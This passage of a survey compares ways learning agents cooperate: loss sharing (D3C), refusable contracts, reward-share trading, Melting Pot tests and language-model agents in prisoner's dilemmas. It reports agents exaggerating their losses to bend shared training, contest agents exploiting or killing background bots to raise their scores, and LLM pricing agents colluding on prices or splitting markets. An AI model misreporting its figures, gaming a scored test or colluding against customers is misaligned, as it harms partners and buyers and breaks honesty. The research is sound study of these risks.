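In the last row of the table, agent 2 multiplies its reported loss by ten. Both agents then train on 0.5 times agent 1's loss plus 5 times agent 2's, and choose numbers that suit agent 2. If agent 2 exaggerates by a factor of k, its loss is 2/(1 + k)² and agent 1's is 2k²/(1 + k)². Any factor above about 2.4 leaves agent 1 worse off than with no sharing. If agent 1 also exaggerated tenfold, both losses would return to 0.5, but each agent would then gain by exaggerating a little more.

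D3C has no safeguard against this. Budget balance requires only that the mixed losses add up to the reported ones, and they still do. The rule for changing weights doesn't help either, because it responds to an agent's mixed loss. If both agents start at 0.5 with equal weights, agent 1's mixed loss falls from 2.75 to 0.91 as they learn, while its original loss rises from 0.5 to 1.65. With ε at 0, agent 1 would keep the weights that harm it because its mixed loss is falling.

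The same thing can happen without dishonesty. If agent 1 measures delays in minutes and agent 2 measures them in seconds, agent 2's figures are 60 times as large, and agent 1 ends up with a loss of about 1.93. Units are easy to convert, but it is harder to decide how much an hour's delay to one company matters compared with an hour's delay to another.

Agents can therefore share losses safely only if they can check one another's figures and agree on a common scale. Both are easy in Coins, where every agent can see who picked up which coin and the rules fix the points. A company's costs are harder to check, and the company would gain by overstating them. D3C agents do not check the rewards that others broadcast before using them.

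### Whether sharers do better than selfish agents

Gemp and colleagues prove that D3C agents can do better than selfish ones in a mixed group. The proof is for their smooth prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses separately how much to cooperate with each other player. The D3C agents cooperate with one another and defect against the selfish agents, which defect against everyone.

When k of n players use D3C, each D3C agent has a loss of n − 2 + 1/k and each selfish agent has a loss of n − 1/k. The table shows these losses for a group of ten.

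| D3C agents | Loss of each D3C agent | Loss of each selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 9 | 8.11 | 9.89 |
| 10 | 8.1 | – |

A single D3C agent does no better than the selfish agents, because it has nobody to cooperate with. When there are two or more D3C agents, they do better than the selfish ones, and an agent that left the D3C group would increase its own loss.

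This result depends heavily on the game. Players can direct their cooperation at particular partners, so the D3C agents can exclude anyone that doesn't share. Each player also prefers the others to defect against one another, so the selfish agents do worse when the D3C agents cooperate among themselves. That is why a selfish agent's loss rises above 9 as more of the others adopt D3C. The proof also assumes that the D3C agents will reach the lowest total loss for their subgroup.

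The result reverses in a game where everyone benefits from cooperation. Suppose each of ten agents can take on a loss of 1 to lower the loss of each of the other nine by 0.5. If five agents share their losses, each of the five does this, because it adds 1 to its own loss but lowers the other four sharers' losses by a total of 2. Each sharer gains 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, while each selfish agent gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Cleanup is closer to this game, because agents that never clean can still eat the apples that clean water produces.

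### Contracts that agents can refuse

In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let agents agree to payments before they play:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which sets the rewards that agents will pay one another depending on the state of the game and their actions. It can also include a payment for signing.
2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects the contract, and a single rejection is enough to stop it.
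3. If everyone accepts, the payments apply automatically for the rest of the game. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Under the contract, a player that defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector and its partner then both end up with −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players accept the contract because they expect −1 with it and −2 without it.

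Agents may still take any action, but a payment they agreed to in advance changes which action is best. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast these payments with gifts, which cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

They prove that contracts lead to the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its own policy at any point in the game, including in situations that never arise in practice. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening not to clean even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

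The proof uses a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan. The fine is R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward an agent can get in one step and γ is the discount factor. If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the fine is 100. The proposer then sets the signing payment so that every other agent is exactly as well off as it would be without a contract.

In the example with two losses, agent 1 could propose that both choose 0.5 and that agent 2 pay 0.5 to sign. Agent 2 would then have a total loss of 1, the same as without a contract, and agent 1 would have a loss of 0. Agent 2's right to refuse the contract protects it from the loss of 1.11 it had under one-sided sharing, but agent 1, as the proposer, gets the whole benefit.

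Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly unfair in some settings, although the unfairness doesn't matter in others, such as when a fleet of robots must coordinate locations. They suggest limiting the size of payments, which could lower the total. If agents take turns proposing, they can also miss the best outcome, because an agent may act to improve its bargaining position before the next proposal.

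The theorem also assumes that everyone sees the whole state, all actions and the reward function. Once a contract is in force, an agent can't change what it owes by exaggerating its losses, because payments depend on what happened in the game. But if rewards were private, an agent could exaggerate them before agreeing to a contract, for example by claiming that it would do well without one and so needed better terms.

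### Learning which contracts to accept

In practice, agents have to learn what a contract is worth before they can sensibly accept or reject it. An agent that hasn't learned to clean may reject a contract that rewards cleaning. Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a two-stage method called MOCA. For the first nine-tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each. The researchers then freeze this behaviour and train the agents to propose contracts and to accept or reject them.

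The contract experiments used two, four and eight agents, and each was run five times. The games included Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game in which an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. For each step of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and each car loses 1. The group therefore does best if the cars give way, but they have no reason to do so unless the ambulance gives them points in return.

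In these three games, MOCA produced at least as much total reward as a single controller trained to maximise the total, except in two-agent Harvest, where separate selfish agents did best because the map was large enough for them to keep out of each other's way. In several other cases, MOCA beat the single controller because the controller, which had to choose from every combination of the agents' actions, failed to learn to maximise the total. Matching the controller therefore doesn't show that the contracts reached the best possible total.

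MOCA also weakened agents' right to refuse contracts during training. While agents were learning to propose and accept contracts, the algorithm counted the responses of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. In a group of eight, it ignored five of the seven agents that could have objected. This helped the agents explore more contracts, but it makes the larger experiments a weaker test of agreements that need everyone's consent.

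### Trading shares in rewards

Agents can also trade shares in their future rewards, as Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) propose in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*. Each agent starts with all of its own shares. Two agents trade only if both want to, and each then gives the other the same percentage of its own reward.

Kölle and colleagues use the same prisoner's dilemma as Christoffersen and colleagues. If each player holds half of the other's reward, a lone defector and its partner each get (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5. These payoffs are the same as under the contract that fines defectors 1.5, but the shares depend only on the players' rewards, so they don't require identifying which actions are defections.

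Kölle and colleagues compared several ways of sharing:

| Rule | Result | Combined reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Both defect | −4 |
| Compulsory equal split | Both cooperate | −2 |
| Equal split only in rounds when both choose it | Both defect | −4 |
| Trade in blocks of 50% | Both cooperate, after first moving towards defection | −2 |

The third and fourth rules both require consent, but only the fourth led to cooperation. This is probably because an agent can leave the third rule's equal split in any round, and gains by leaving when it defects. Once agents have traded shares under the fourth rule, neither can buy its own back without the other's agreement. Consent may therefore be more useful if it binds agents for a while.

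The researchers also let agents trade in blocks of 10%. A player in this game does better by cooperating once it holds less than two-thirds of its own reward. The agents cooperated, and holding only about 40% of their own rewards seemed to be enough to stop them from defecting again.

In two-player Cleanup, Kölle and colleagues let each agent state at the start of an episode how much of its reward it wanted to keep. The higher figure applied to both, so either agent could refuse to share by choosing 100%. The agent that started near the river learned to clean while the other collected apples. They earned very little without sharing, but even with it their combined reward reached only about 11, and Kölle and colleagues were unsure whether it would stay there.

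Kölle and colleagues argue that agents have no clear way to exploit a market in which they trade shares of their rewards. But in the experiments, rewards came directly from the game, so agents could not misreport them. An agent that could exaggerate its losses would pass part of an imaginary loss to its partner. Trading equal percentages could also be unfair between agents with very different incomes, since 10% of a reward of 100 is worth far more than 10% of a reward of 1. The researchers suggest using a broker to set prices.

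### Whether contracts bring labels back

The contracts Christoffersen and colleagues tested contain labels. In Cleanup, the other agents pay up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removes. In Harvest, an agent pays up to 10 for taking an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of five. The researchers had to recognise that removing waste is helpful and taking isolated apples is harmful before the agents could negotiate over either.

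These labels are less risky than the ones a reciprocating agent uses, because agents choose the size of the payment and can reject a contract or set the payment to zero if the label is useless. A poor label may leave them without a good contract, but it won't lead them to punish an innocent partner unless they agree to it.

The theorem needs no hand-written labels because it allows a different payment for every combination of state and actions. Such a contract still separates acceptable behaviour from departures, and somebody has to find the best joint plan before writing it. It would also be enormous, because even when the next state always shows which agent departed from the plan, the contract may need a number for every pair of states, or a million numbers for a game with 1,000 states. Christoffersen and colleagues say that learning which features of a game to put in a contract is future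 work.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches payments directly to actions, which is easier in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma because there are only a few combinations of actions to consider.

A designer therefore has to choose between using information about behaviour and using reported rewards. Contracts based on behaviour need someone to identify the behaviour that matters, but other agents may be able to check whether it happened. Reward shares and D3C don't need anyone to identify that behaviour, but they rely on reported rewards, which may be harder to check.

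### When the lowest total ruins one agent

Honest agents that agree to share losses can still disagree about the goal. In an example that Gemp and colleagues call "Efficient but Unfair", agent 1's loss is x₁² and agent 2's is x₂² − 1.1x₁², and the agents can make x₁ and x₂ as large as they like.

If both agents are selfish, each chooses 0 and has a loss of 0. If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 0, agent 1 loses 100 and agent 2 gains 110, so the total loss is −10. Larger values of x₁ lower the total further, because agent 2 always gains slightly more than agent 1 loses. An algorithm that minimised the total would therefore increase agent 1's loss without limit.

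D3C stopped before this happened, with a loss of 1.079 for agent 1 and −1.162 for agent 2. Gemp and colleagues call this implicit inequity aversion, but D3C doesn't compare the two losses and isn't designed to equalize them. It stopped because agent 1's weight on its own loss had become about 1.1 times its weight on agent 2's, and at that ratio changing x₁ has no effect on agent 1's mixed loss. D3C limited the harm to agent 1, but agent 1 was still worse off than under selfish play.

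The example may also reflect a mistake in the scale of agent 1's loss. Gemp and colleagues point out that agent 1's true loss might be 2x₁². The total would then be 0.9x₁² + x₂², which is lowest when x₁ and x₂ are both 0, and the conflict between efficiency and fairness would disappear. Minimising the total makes sense only if one unit of loss matters equally to every agent.

An alternative is to minimise the largest loss in the group. This would choose x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 in the unfair game, because any other value of x₁ gives agent 1 a positive loss. Gemp and colleagues define an egalitarian price of anarchy on this basis: the largest individual loss at the worst equilibrium, divided by the smallest value that the largest loss could have. They also derive a limit for a single learning step:

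egalitarian local price of anarchy ≤ 1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log(max f_i) + Σ‖g_i‖² / (M max f_i) )

Here max f_i is the largest loss of any agent, and the other symbols mean the same as in the limit for total loss. When M is very large, only the growth of the largest loss matters.

Gemp and colleagues did not turn the egalitarian limit into a learning rule. The original limit contains a separate term for each agent, so each agent can work on its own. The egalitarian limit requires agents to know who is worst off, so they would again need honestly reported losses on a common scale. It also depends only on the worst-off agent's loss, so losses of 5, 5 and 5 would count as better than losses of 6, 0 and 0, even though they total 15 rather than 6.

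Fairness may also depend on how a group divides its work. In Cleanup, training on the total loss left two agents cleaning while the other three ate. D3C agents took turns, and all earned some reward in the three runs that Gemp and colleagues plot. Penalising inequality targets this kind of result directly, but D3C has no term that would reliably produce it.

### How concern for others can keep a group stuck

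Caring about the total can also stop agents from reaching the best total. Suppose two drivers each have a direct route and a detour:

- **Driver 1** can take road A directly, or take road B and then a lane that adds 15 minutes.
- **Driver 2** can take road B directly, or take road A and then a separate lane that adds 15 minutes.

Roads A and B each take 10 minutes for every driver on them, so two drivers on the same road need 20 minutes each.

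| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 1's minutes | Driver 2's minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Direct | Detour | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Detour | Detour | 25 | 25 | 50 |

A selfish driver always takes the direct route because it is faster whatever the other driver does. The only equilibrium is therefore the best outcome, and the price of anarchy is 1.

Now suppose the drivers share their losses equally and both happen to be taking detours. If driver 1 switched to the direct route, it would save 5 minutes but delay driver 2 by another 10. The total would rise from 50 to 55, so driver 1 stays on its detour, and so does driver 2. The price of anarchy rises to 50/20 = 2.5. The drivers can get stuck this way whenever each passes on more than a third of its loss.

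This is a small case of the effect that Chen and colleagues study in congestion games, where full altruism raises the worst-case price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3. They credit Caragiannis and colleagues with the result for players who all have the same level of altruism. For groups with different levels, they prove an upper limit of

(5 + 2α_max + 2α_min) / (2 − α_max + 2α_min)

where α_max and α_min are the highest and lowest levels of altruism in the group. If some players are fully altruistic and others are selfish, the limit is 7. The true worst case may be lower, but the guarantee is much weaker than for a group of entirely selfish or entirely altruistic players.

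Altruism has the opposite effect in some models of heavy traffic. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes earlier research on games with infinitely many players, each of whom adds negligible congestion. In these games, the price of anarchy falls as altruism increases. The two-driver example suggests why. If each driver were a large stream of traffic, a few cars could switch to the direct route and lower the total immediately, and the rest could follow.

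D3C starts drivers off nearly selfish, which offers some protection because they would leave the detours before they began to share much of their losses. If a designer started the same drivers with equal weights, they could get stuck on them.

### People outside the group

Total loss covers only the agents included in the calculation. Gemp and colleagues simulated an election with two parties, each with two candidates. Attacking a rival from the same party helps a candidate at first but harms the party in the final contest. With D3C, each candidate ended up keeping about 46% of its loss and passing about 46% to its party colleague and about 4% to each opponent. The candidates had formed two teams, cooperating within their own party and still competing with the other.

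Gemp and colleagues wanted this result because an election should remain a contest. But the same kind of cooperation can be harmful when the team members are supposed to compete. Suppose two sellers each pay $4 for every item they sell. There are 100 buyers, of whom 60 would pay up to $10 and 40 would pay up to $6. Prices are in whole dollars, everyone buys from the cheaper seller, and sellers with equal prices split the customers evenly. Each buyer's benefit is the most they would have paid minus the price.

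| Price both sellers charge | Items sold | Profit for each seller | Buyers' benefit | Total for sellers and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100 | $50 | $340 | $440 |
| $10 | 60 | $180 | $0 | $360 |

If both sellers charge $10, a selfish one could cut its price to $9, take all the customers and earn $300. Two sellers that shared their profits equally would not do this, because it would lower their combined profit from $360 to $300. A method that measures only the sellers' losses would count the $10 price as successful cooperation. A contract that fined a seller $150 for undercutting could also keep both prices at $10, because the seller would be left with only $150.

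Because D3C does not depend on what actions mean, it cannot distinguish a useful agreement from a price-fixing cartel, which is a weakness here.

Research on pricing algorithms shows that learning agents can reach such outcomes without D3C or any label for collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues that used Q-learning agents, which learn the long-term value of each action. In repeated pricing games, these agents learned to charge more than the competitive price.

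Large language models can do the same. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report that pricing agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level in markets with few sellers, without being told to collude. Small changes to apparently harmless phrases in the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went. In an August 2026 version, Fish and colleagues identify concern about price wars as one cause and find similar results in auctions.

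Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studies language-model agents acting as firms that sell several products and choose how much of each to supply. The agents tended to split the products between them, which reduces competition even if they never discuss prices.

These agents pursued their own profits and did not share losses, so the studies don't show that loss sharing causes collusion. They show that a group can reach an outcome that benefits its members and harms its customers without anyone describing that outcome in advance. Loss sharing would make the members' combined profit an explicit part of what each agent learns to increase.

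A designer could include the buyers' losses in the total. In the example, that would rule out a price of $10, because the total gain is $440 at any price from $4 to $6 and only $360 at $10. But the total would not help the designer choose between $4 and $6, which divide the same $440 differently. The designer would also need a reliable estimate of the buyers' losses. The sellers would have little reason to consent, because their combined profit would be at most $200, compared with the $360 they could make by sharing losses only with each other.

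## Whether cooperation holds with new partners and in language-model agents

Agents can learn to cooperate in a way that works only with the partners they trained with. In Cleanup, an agent that learned to eat while two familiar partners cleaned may keep eating in a new group where nobody cleans. Language models have already learned what words such as "cooperate" mean, so an action's name can change what they do even when its payoff stays the same.

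### How Melting Pot changes an agent's partners

Melting Pot, the suite of games introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), tests agents with partners they have never met. Researchers train a group, the focal population, in one environment. They then place some of its members among bots, the background population, and measure the focal agents' average reward. The map and rules stay the same, and the agents get no practice with their new partners.

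The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios, each combining an environment with a background population. Its designers expected good solutions to require an understanding of trust, generosity, forgiveness, reciprocity, stubbornness and deception. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also tests agents on unfamiliar partners in familiar environments. The suite now has more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios.

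In some scenarios the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. In others they are the minority and must adapt to an established group's habits. The number of focal agents in a scenario is not known during training, so fixed roles are risky. If a test drew three of the five agents in Gemp and colleagues' Cleanup group at random and added two free riders, it would include both of the group's cleaners only 30% of the time.

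The focal agents don't need labels for cooperation, but the people who build the bots do, because they choose rewards to produce a behaviour they already have in mind. For example, one bot cleans the river only when others are cleaning, and another, like Grim, never cooperates again after a defection. The test therefore covers only the kinds of new partner that its designers thought of.

### What the Melting Pot contest found

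*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four environments: a berry-growing game, a game about claiming territory, a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players gather resources before they meet, and Clean Up. Teams could practise on 22 scenarios, and the final test used 51 others. A score of 1 matched the best result from earlier methods, and 0 the worst.

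Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1. Their methods included reward shaping, training on summed rewards, and a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each environment instead of using learning, and refined the rules by watching how they performed.

In Clean Up, the winner's agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. A cleaner went to eat apples if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or had seen enough other players in the water. In the territory game, each agent opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated a neighbour as an outsider if it didn't do the same.

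The ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards, so a team could score well by treating the background bots badly. Trivedi and colleagues describe two focal agents that killed the only bot in the territory game and then shared its land. In Clean Up, some focal agents started cleaning to prompt reciprocating bots to join in, then went back to eating. High-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. The organisers concluded that future contests should also measure how the background population fares.

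Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to find which abilities lay behind the scores. They started with 16 demands a scenario might make, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept seven. Their model gives each entry a base chance and an ability for each demand. To predict a score, it takes the ability for each demand that is present and the base chance for each that is absent, then multiplies the seven numbers. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 for reciprocity. Its predicted score is 0.95⁷, about 0.70, in a scenario with none of the demands, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, about 0.37, in one that requires only reciprocity.

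The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The highest-scoring entries therefore gained much of their advantage where little cooperation was needed. The base chance also reflects general skills, such as finding a route to an apple, so this doesn't show that these entries avoided cooperating on purpose. Tešić and colleagues also dropped every demand that was associated with higher scores, and some of those that remained appeared in few scenarios.

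### How the three approaches cope with strangers

The contest doesn't compare the three approaches directly. Trivedi and colleagues' summary of the leading methods includes no agents that learned how much reward to share, no learned reciprocity like amTFT and no learning-aware agents. The closest tests come from smaller experiments.

| Approach | Likely weakness with strangers | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
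| Shared losses | Selfish partners exploit the agent | In Coins, agents trained on summed rewards lost heavily to defectors |
| Reciprocity | The agent misreads what a stranger is doing | In Coins, a new selfish learner learned to cooperate with amTFT |
| Learning-aware agents | Training included too few kinds of partner | Without varied fixed partners, Weis and colleagues' agents ended in mutual defection |

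The first prediction has the clearest support, at least for agents that share everything and then stop learning. The contest team that trained on summed rewards had a related problem. Its agents behaved badly in Clean Up and the berry game when training included no competitors, so the team added other players, including a selfish one in Clean Up. The team's entry beat the earlier methods, but it used hand-written strategies in some games, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of shared rewards. For D3C, the nearest evidence is Gemp and colleagues' proof about mixed groups, which covers only one game.

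Lerer and Peysakhovich's test shows that a reciprocating agent can teach a newcomer to cooperate, but not that it would recognise a stranger with a different way of cooperating. Two of the contest's practice scenarios for Clean Up placed focal agents among bots that took turns. In one scenario the bots cleaned first, and in the other they ate first. A reciprocating agent could mistake the bots that ate first for free riders and stop cleaning before the bots' turn to clean came.

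The third prediction has direct support only from the prisoner's dilemma, but the contest team's experience suggests that variety also matters for agents with shared rewards.

### What a partner's history and identity add

An agent might cope better with strangers if it could see how they had treated others. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested this with 32 agents that learned both whom to play and how to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents saw each candidate partner's last 1, 5 or 10 moves. In half the settings, they also saw a number identifying the candidate. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

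For agents without the code number, the length of the history made no significant difference to the final level of cooperation. When agents had the code number and one past move, less than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. When they had that number and 5 or 10 past moves, more than half did, and the results overlapped with those of agents without it.

Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each agent has to learn. Other agents rarely choose a defector as a partner, so it mainly plays with the partner it has picked and only has to learn to exploit that one. Others choose a cooperator often, so it meets many partners. If it recognises them by number, it has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. A longer history lets it respond to defection by any partner.

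More history also had a drawback, since it could help exploiters pick out unconditional cooperators. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat can look identical after a single move, but over ten moves the tit-for-tat player is more likely to have defected, so exploiters can avoid it. Without code numbers, cooperation peaked after about 100,000 rounds with the longer histories, but with one past move it had spread within the first 50,000.

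The researchers also assigned partners at random on networks, and agents with more neighbours tended to defect more. Meeting a different partner each time is like having a low discount factor, because the partner that retaliates may not be the one the agent exploited. With this study's payoffs and a tit-for-tat partner, permanent cooperation is worth 20 and permanent defection −19.5 at a discount factor of 0.99, but both are worth 0.25 at a discount factor of 0.2.

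No newcomers joined these populations after training. An agent could learn nothing about a newcomer from its code number, but might still find a record of its past moves useful. Those moves, however, were already labelled C and D. In Harvest, where actions have no such labels, a stranger's last ten steps would mainly show where it had walked.

Researchers can also tell an agent how similar its partner is. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and will make the same choice with probability p. A player then expects 3p from cooperating and 4 − 3p from defecting, so cooperating looks better if p is above two-thirds. This reasoning treats a player's choice as evidence of its partner's choice, even though it doesn't cause that choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and found that it could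 induce cooperation. GPT-4o, however, chose almost at random at every score, and its cooperation rose only slowly as the score increased. Cooperation based on similarity also became much harder with more than two players.

### What happens when the actions have new names

Researchers can test how much a language model relies on an action's name by changing the name and keeping the game the same. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had each of four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner scored 0. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when the models answered without reasoning beforehand.

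| How the prompt presented the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the prisoner's dilemma, with "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As a neutral task, with the same action names | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As a neutral task, with every payoff doubled and raised by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| As a disguised task, with "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

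The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", and about half the time or less when they weren't. Llama-3-8B, however, defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated much more when the prompt described a neutral task, even with the same action names. Its cooperation also rose when the payoffs changed scale, which makes no strategic difference, though its results varied widely between runs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a cooperation rate measured with one payoff table may reflect the scale or wording instead of a stable trait of the model.

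The models chose their answers with some randomness in the runs shown in the table. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also ran each model once with its most likely answer every time. In these runs, Qwen2.5-32B cooperated in 8% of rounds with "Circle" and "Square", while Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in all of them. The evidence that the word itself sustains cooperation is therefore stronger for Qwen2.5-32B than for Qwen2.5-72B.

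Reasoning also weakened the effect. When the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. The two Qwen models also defected more on average, but their results varied widely between runs.

A model that cooperates perfectly with a copy of itself may not cooperate with other partners. In the named game, each of the three larger models ended up in almost constant mutual defection when paired with Llama-3-8B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Fontana and colleagues, who had models play 100 rounds against partners that defected at different rates. Llama2 and GPT3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were slow to retaliate when defection was rare. Llama3 was uncooperative unless its partner always cooperated. This fits with Llama-3-70B's perfect score against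 itself, since a copy that always cooperates would be such a partner.

A prompt with neutral action names can still influence a model's choices in other ways. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions Blue and Yellow in its tests of Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen models. But its prompt also describes each model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so any cooperation could come from that description instead of the payoffs.

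### What happens when the story changes

The situation a prompt describes can matter even more than the names of the actions. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a prompt from an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari. The payoffs were the same, but one version described a business meeting between chief executives and the other a conversation between friends. The table shows how often each model cooperated in three of the four games.

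| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: business | Prisoner's dilemma: friends | Stag Hunt: business | Stag Hunt: friends | Prisoner's Delight: business | Prisoner's Delight: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 17% | 34% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 57% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

GPT-4 went from never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly always cooperating. GPT-3.5's smaller change isn't evidence of better play, because it still usually defected in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

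The rates are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them from the earlier study's charts. Each rate is based on 300 decisions, so reading errors could hardly explain the largest differences. But the models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

GPT-4's change of behaviour isn't clearly a mistake, because the second story described the friends as aiming for a compromise, and a model could reasonably take that as what they wanted. If friends care about each other's results, the points in the table leave out part of what matters to them. A designer who wants a model to consider only the points therefore has to tell it to.

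The numbers in a prompt can suggest cooperation even when the wording is neutral. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines games in which a group must reach a target within a set number of rounds. Suppose five agents need to contribute 100 points over ten rounds. An equal split is 2 points per agent per round, and a model that contributes this amount looks cooperative whether or not its choice depends on the risk or the other players. Varying the risk and the partners' behaviour can show whether its contributions respond to either.

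In open-ended text environments, there may be no fixed list of actions to rename. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describes a successor to the Melting Pot contest that placed language-model agents in worlds resembling tabletop role-playing games. The agents had to cooperate in groups that included strangers, in situations they had not met during development. This is closer to how people might use such agents, but it makes the effect of a partner harder to separate from the effect of the wording.

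### Training language models on rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open-source models in games without cooperative labels. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, they called the actions A and B. In a second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and the agents value at least one type differently. If together they claim more of a type than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its claim.

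Suppose there are only ten hats and ten books. Agent 1 values hats at 10 and books at 1, and agent 2 values hats at 1 and books at 10. The table shows their scores.

| | Agent 2 claims only books | Agent 2 claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 claims only hats** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **Agent 1 claims everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, although the agents only submit numbers. A claim for ten hats can be cooperative or greedy, depending on how much each agent values hats that round.

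In a third game, Trust-and-Split, each agent privately knows how much it values a pile of coins. The agents exchange messages before claiming a share, and they do best as a pair if they tell the truth and leave more coins to the one that values them more.

The models began with cooperative tendencies but became greedy in all three games when each agent trained on its own reward. They were trained with GRPO, which reinforces actions that led to better results than other attempts from the same starting conditions. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which Piche and colleagues ran with low reasoning effort and found too cooperative.

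They then used Advantage Alignment, a learning-aware method that needs less computation than LOLA. An agent's advantage, A, is how much better an action turns out for it than expected. The method reinforces agent 1's action at time t in proportion to

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum covers all earlier steps k, γ is the discount, and β sets how much weight the second term has. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and agent 1's latest action costs it 1 point but gains agent 2 a further 2 points. If agent 1 did 1 point better than expected on the only previous step, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.62, so training reinforces the helpful action. If agent 1 did 1 point worse than expected, the total is −2.62, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when things have been going well for it and to stop helping when they haven't. Nobody has to label an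 action as help.

Agents trained this way earned more together in all three games than agents trained only on their own rewards, and they resisted greedy partners. Piche and colleagues also froze one of these agents and trained a selfish learner against it, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich had done in Coins. The learner moved towards cooperation instead of exploiting the agent. The agent had played some of its training games with earlier versions of itself, which may have helped by adding variety.

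This is the best evidence here that learning-aware training can prepare language models for a new selfish partner. It covers only two-agent games, and the new partners learned in the same environments. Training also requires a measure of how well the partner is doing, though the finished agent doesn't need one.

Learning-aware language models can also exploit partners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) presents ShapeLLM, a method for training language-model agents to influence how others learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning partners were steered towards outcomes that maximised the trained agents' payoff. The agents also steered partners towards mutually beneficial outcomes in Stag Hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma.

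### Whether labels help language models

Descriptive action names can help language models cooperate. In the game used by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, two copies of Llama-3-70B earned 3 points each per round when the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the actions were named "Circle" and "Square", each copy cooperated about half the time. Two players that cooperated at that rate, independently of each other, would average about 2.25 points each per round.

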